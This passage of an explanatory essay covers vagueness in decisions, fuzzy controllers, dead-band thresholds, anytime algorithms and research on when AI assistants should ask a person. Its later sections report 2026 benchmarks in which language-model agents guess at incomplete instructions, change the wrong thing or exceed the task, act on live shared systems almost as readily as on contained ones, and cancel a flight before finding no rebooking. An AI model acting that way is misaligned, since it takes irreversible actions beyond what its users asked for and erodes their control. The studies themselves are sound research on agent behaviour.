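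Adam Elga found another problem. Suppose Alpha can earn 1 extra unit by putting off the decision for five minutes. If he expects to choose at random later, delaying is worth 56 on one kind of sharpening and −94 on the other. Investing now is better on the first kind and rejecting now is better on the second, so delaying is never best, even though it earns him the extra unit and closes off no options. To make delaying the right choice, Williams suggests that Alpha could assess complete plans instead of single acts, or treat each choice as making up his mind about whether he is Omega.

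The rule for discarding sharpenings makes a prediction about the sorites argument. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted places to draw the line in a series of patches that changes from red to orange. Someone who has already called 90 borderline patches red has ruled out 90 of these places, so she will call the next patch red with probability 9/10, even though it is almost orange. This fits the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer. Williams notes that people who switch to "not red" often go back and relabel earlier patches, which the model doesn't explain.

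Alpha's difficulty doesn't come from limited measurement, memory or computing time. He already knows exactly what the Cabinet will do, and an unlimited agent with the same concerns would face the same table. If he cared instead about how much of his memory and character Omega would keep, as the philosopher Derek Parfit recommended, he could discount Omega's riches accordingly, and his problem would be exact. Williams rules this out by assuming that personal identity is what matters.

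The operator can similarly avoid the problem if she can say how much each arrangement of people on the pavement matters to her. The robot could then use her ranking and ignore the word "crowded". If she has no such ranking, she can't get one by learning exactly where everyone is standing.

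## Designing systems that must act on imprecise information

The robot has to drive at some speed, even if the operator has never decided how much each arrangement of people matters to her. With a single threshold of 15 people, it would drop from full speed to a crawl when one more person stepped onto the pavement. Engineers can avoid such jumps or reduce their effects in several ways.

### A fuzzy controller

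A fuzzy controller turns a few rules in vague words into an exact output. Suppose the operator writes three:

- If the pavement is quiet, drive at 6 km/h.
- If the pavement is busy, drive at 4 km/h.
- If the pavement is crowded, drive at 1 km/h.

She also chooses how well each word fits each number of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Quiet" scores 1 up to 5 people and falls steadily to 0 at 10. "Busy" rises from 0 at 5 people to 1 at 10, then falls to 0 at 20. "Crowded" rises from 0 at 10 people to 1 at 20. The controller multiplies each rule's speed by its score, adds up the results, and divides that sum by the total of the scores.

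| People | Quiet | Busy | Crowded | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

A fifteenth person now slows the robot by only 0.3 km/h, so it treats two nearly identical pavements in nearly the same way.

Rules can also combine conditions. Suppose the operator adds "if the pavement is crowded and slippery, stop", and "slippery" scores 0.7 today. A common choice is to give the rule the lower of its two conditions' scores, as Bellman and Zadeh did with goals and constraints. With 14 people, "crowded" scores 0.4, so the new rule does too. This raises the total of the scores to 1.4 and lowers the speed from 2.8 to 2 km/h.

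The controller itself is precise. With the first three rules, its speed follows a curve that the operator could have drawn without words, by joining three points with straight lines. Words may make the rules easier to write and read, but they don't determine the scores, just as "soon" didn't determine the scores for journey times. The number of rules can also grow quickly, since three words for each of five measurements give 243 combinations to write and test.

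Averaging fails when the sensible options are far apart. If a lamp post is straight ahead of a robot, "steer left" and "steer right" may both score 0.5, and averaging them would send the robot into the post. The robot has to pick a side, and by Buridan's principle, no fixed time limit is long enough for it to do so in every case.

### Separate on and off thresholds

The pool's heater is either on or off, so a controller can't average the two settings. If the heater switches at exactly 21 degrees and the probe's readings vary by a tenth of a degree, it may turn on and off every few seconds when the water is close to 21.

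The usual remedy is a dead band between two thresholds. Suppose the heater turns on when the water falls below 20.5 degrees and off when it rises above 21.5. An error of a tenth of a degree can't move the reading from one threshold to the other, so the rapid switching stops. If the water cools by a quarter of a degree an hour with the heater off and warms by half a degree an hour with it on, the heater runs for two hours and stays off for four, so it turns on four times a day. Setting the thresholds 0.4 degrees apart would keep the water closer to 21 but make the heater turn on ten times a day.

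With two thresholds, the boundaries are still exact. A heater that is off stays off at 20.51 degrees but turns on at 20.49. Between the thresholds, the heater can be on or off at the same temperature, depending on which threshold the water crossed last.

### Stopping early with a usable answer

A system that may run out of time can keep a usable answer ready and improve it until it has to act. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm. A robot planning a delivery could start with the route it took yesterday and replace it whenever it finds a faster one. If the customer wants it to leave now, it takes the best route it has found.

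Some planning methods need a time limit in advance because they divide up the whole period before they start. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make such a method interruptible. A robot runs it with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the last finished plan. If someone interrupts it after 14 seconds, it has finished the four-second plan and is still working on the eight-second one. The last finished plan always had more than a quarter of the total time, all of which the robot could have spent on one plan if it had known the deadline.

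An anytime algorithm only helps when a partial search produces something useful. If an agent tries half the combinations of a safe without finding the right one, the safe is still locked. The algorithm also doesn't determine when to stop, which depends on how much harm further delay would do. And it only improves the robot's answer to a question already posed, so the robot can't learn how much its operator minds crowds by running it longer.

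### When a robot should ask

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study when an AI assistant should ask a person before acting. The assistant has no aims of its own. It tries to do what the person wants, which it has to learn from her past choices. It can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer, in which case she accepts or rejects the proposal.

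The person can make mistakes because she has a limit of discernibility, σ. When two options are equally good for her, she picks each half the time. If one is better by σ, she picks it 76% of the time, and if it is better by 3σ, 98% of the time. In a second version of the model, she can say that she can't tell two options apart whenever they differ by σ or less. This is essentially Luce's semiorder, with utility in place of sweetness. Making her choose anyway adds errors to the data the robot learns from.

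One of their examples is a program that helps a shop employee handle refund requests. To simplify, suppose a refund would leave the shop either €10 better or €10 worse off than doing nothing, and the employee would judge correctly 90% of the time. The table gives the expected gain in euros.

| Robot's probability that the refund is right | Refund at once | Do nothing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
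| 80% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The robot should ask when its probability is between 10% and 90%. If asking costs €1 of the employee's time, the range narrows to 20–80%.

A robot that keeps only its single best estimate of what a person wants treats that estimate as certain. It therefore never expects to gain by asking someone who can make mistakes, even when its estimate is wrong. If the person never made mistakes, the robot would expect asking to work as well as acting on its own best choice, so any drawback to asking would lead it to act alone. Benavoli and colleagues prove these results for their model and conclude that an assistant must represent its uncertainty to defer to a fallible person.

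In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When the robot kept only a best estimate, it never deferred. Three other versions kept a whole probability distribution and made decisions broadly similar to one another's, even when the distribution was only an approximation.

In this model, a robot must represent its uncertainty, but doing so is not enough. At 95%, the robot in the table issues the refund without asking. That policy is right if the robot's probabilities are accurate, but an overconfident robot would skip the question in the cases where it most needed the answer.

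### Choices between incomparable options

Sometimes a person can't choose because the options are good in different ways. Suppose that, on scales where higher is better, a refund scores 8 for customer satisfaction and 2 for cost, while a repair scores 4 and 5. She can easily tell the options apart, but neither is better on both scales, and she may have no fixed rate for trading satisfaction against cost.

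If someone makes her choose anyway, she may give satisfaction a slightly different weight each time. She picks the refund when that weight is above about 0.43, so if the weight varies evenly between 0.35 and 0.55, she picks the refund about 61% of the time and the repair otherwise. A robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will conclude that she keeps making mistakes, although she is consistent in that she would never choose an option that was worse on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues show that the apparent errors increase with how much the two scales disagree about the options.

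Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer "I can't compare these", and to have the robot learn several scales instead of one. Language models are commonly trained on data from people who had to pick the better of two answers, a procedure they call flawed from the start. That may be too strong, because their own results show that a robot that mistakes incomparability for error can still defer, as long as it is uncertain enough about what the person wants. The larger problem is that the robot treats a real conflict between the person's aims as noise, so it can't tell her that its question is about that conflict.

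### How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions

An AI agent based on a language model can ask a question in plain words at almost any point, but experiments in 2026 found that most agents seldom do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting folder permissions. One version has complete instructions, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact line count becomes a request for a suitable summary. The team tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands), for a total of 20,160 runs.

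| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When instructions were incomplete, the agents asked a question in 27% of runs in one harness and in 9% to 11% in the other three. The zero in the last row is due in large part to the scoring, because agents failed if they broke a rule nobody had told them about.

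Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that coding agents also tend to guess. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and tested five combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, agents asked questions in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, and changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 27% to 46%.

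The most important factor was whether the instruction identified the object to change. When it named the object exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", the figure was only 9%. Agents were almost as ready to act on shared live systems, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone, as on small contained ones.

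Agents asked for clarification more often as the object became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intention did. With vaguer intentions, one agent's rate of asking rose from 30% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the object is unclear, the agent has a list of candidates to ask about, but when the intention is vague, it has nothing specific to ask.

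Agents that write research reports have a similar weakness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions and gave the vaguer questions to three agents. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little warning of the problem. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons, though this may only mean that agents notice missing details when a question is especially unclear.

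An agent that asked about everything would be no use either. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for both faults with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other, so an agent that always acts, or never does, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right, and skill at the tasks only weakly predicted skill at holding back. Some agents held back too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it first and then reported that no other flight had a suitable seat.

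### What helped

In some tests, agents solved many more tasks when they had a way to ask for missing information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from 100 tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Five models from late 2025 solved 39% to 47% of these tasks on their own, and 65% to 78% with a tool for asking a simulated user. On a set of programming tasks, one model asked in 81% of runs and the share it solved rose by 22 percentage points, while three others asked in at most 12% of runs and gained four points or less.

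Which questions an agent asks matters more than how many it asks. When Pu and colleagues told one model that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124. The user's help raised the model's average score by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second, so the extra 142 questions added only 9 points.

Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be harder for an agent to handle than missing information. The agent often made a confident wrong assumption about a phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", but might have noticed if the detail had been missing altogether. The AM-Bench table seems to show the opposite, with missing information doing more harm than ambiguity, but nobody answered the agents' questions in those runs. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assigning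 each run in which an agent asked a question that agent's average result with complete instructions. On that estimate, success rises to 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one, which reverses the order. Success with missing constraints rises only to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about them.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Their training method rewards a model for asking only when the request is ambiguous, and for asking questions whose answers make the correct final answer more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values a question by how far the reply shifts the agent's beliefs towards the user's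 real goal. In one test, an agent trained by the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

These methods suit missing information better than vagueness. In most of the experiments, the researchers removed something from a complete instruction, so the user had a right answer to supply. An operator who has never decided what "crowded" means has no such answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that a useful question must affect the success of the task and that the user must be able to answer it. The operator can't answer "How many people make a pavement crowded?" She may be able to answer "Should I slow down here?" when shown a picture of the pavement, and the robot could learn from a series of such replies, as Benavoli and colleagues describe. In some of them, she would be deciding on the spot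 rather than reporting a boundary she already had in mind.

### Judging an agent by what it had to work with

It seems unfair to call an agent's work incorrect because it broke a rule it never learned of. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes judging correctness by the information, time and resources the agent had, so an agent could fail at its task and still have behaved correctly. Under *AM-Bench*'s scoring, an agent that opened a forbidden file fails even if no one had told it the file was forbidden. Under the proposed standard, the result would depend on whether the agent had any reason to suspect the file was forbidden and a chance to ask.

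A company that wants to know how often its files will be opened needs the first kind of judgement. A developer deciding what to fix needs the second, because training an agent to follow rules it can't discover would be pointless.

If an agent never looked for information, almost anything it did might seem reasonable given how little it knew. The proposal can partly avoid this problem, because the agent must also decide well how hard to look.

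"Reasonable" is harder to define. The proposal includes two tests that engineers could make exact. One is regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best result possible with full information. The other is a minimum acceptable result, adjusted for the agent's resources. Someone still has to choose how much regret to allow or how much to adjust the minimum, and careful reviewers could choose differently. "Reasonable" is also open to a sorites argument, since one second less of checking never seems to turn a reasonable decision into an unreasonable one.

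### Exact rules or standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "no more than 2 km/h when there are 15 or more people", from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Anyone with a speed log and a head count can check whether the robot followed the rule. Checking whether it met the standard takes judgement, so the robot's developers can't be sure beforehand what a court or customer will decide.

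Leaving requirements open causes problems in tests of AI agents. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of 113 programming tasks had requirements that the instructions didn't state and that most otherwise successful models ignored. Two ways of checking the same work could then reach different verdicts. Courts have had the same problem. In the late 1990s, Montana's daytime speed limit for cars was whatever was "reasonable and prudent". In 1998 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour, because the law was too vague for drivers to know what speed was illegal. The state then set a limit of 75.

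Exact rules go wrong in cases their authors didn't foresee. Three small children chasing a ball need special care, while fifteen people sitting on a wall beside the pavement may not. The operator could add exceptions for walls and children, but each would need its own definition, and the list would soon be long and still incomplete.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules suit situations that come up often. Suppose settling an exact rule for crowds takes $5,000 of staff time, while having a person review each doubtful pavement costs $1. The rule becomes cheaper after 5,000 doubtful pavements. For something that happens twice a year, such as a street parade, it makes more sense to give the robot a standard and have it call a person when it is unsure.

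A designer can also combine fixed limits with the agent's own judgement. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends putting the most important limits in a small separate mechanism that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent decides. Verifying such a mechanism is much easier than predicting every plan a language model might produce. The delivery robot could have a circuit that cuts the motor when anything comes within half a metre. When nothing is that close, the robot can use its own judgement about crowds and ask when it is unsure.

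The coding experiments suggest that such limits are most needed on live shared systems. Agents did more than the task required in 60% and 77% of runs on the two kinds of task that involved these systems, compared with at most 38% on the other seven kinds. The agents hardly became more cautious when the stakes were higher, so Ji and colleagues recommend having the operating system block destructive commands or require a person to confirm them.

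An exact limit can only refer to what the mechanism can measure. The robot can measure a distance of half a metre, but the operator wants nobody to feel hemmed in or get hurt. A robot that always keeps half a metre away can still make a narrow pavement unpleasant. If the designer raises the limit to two metres to prevent this, the robot may be unable to use the pavement at all.
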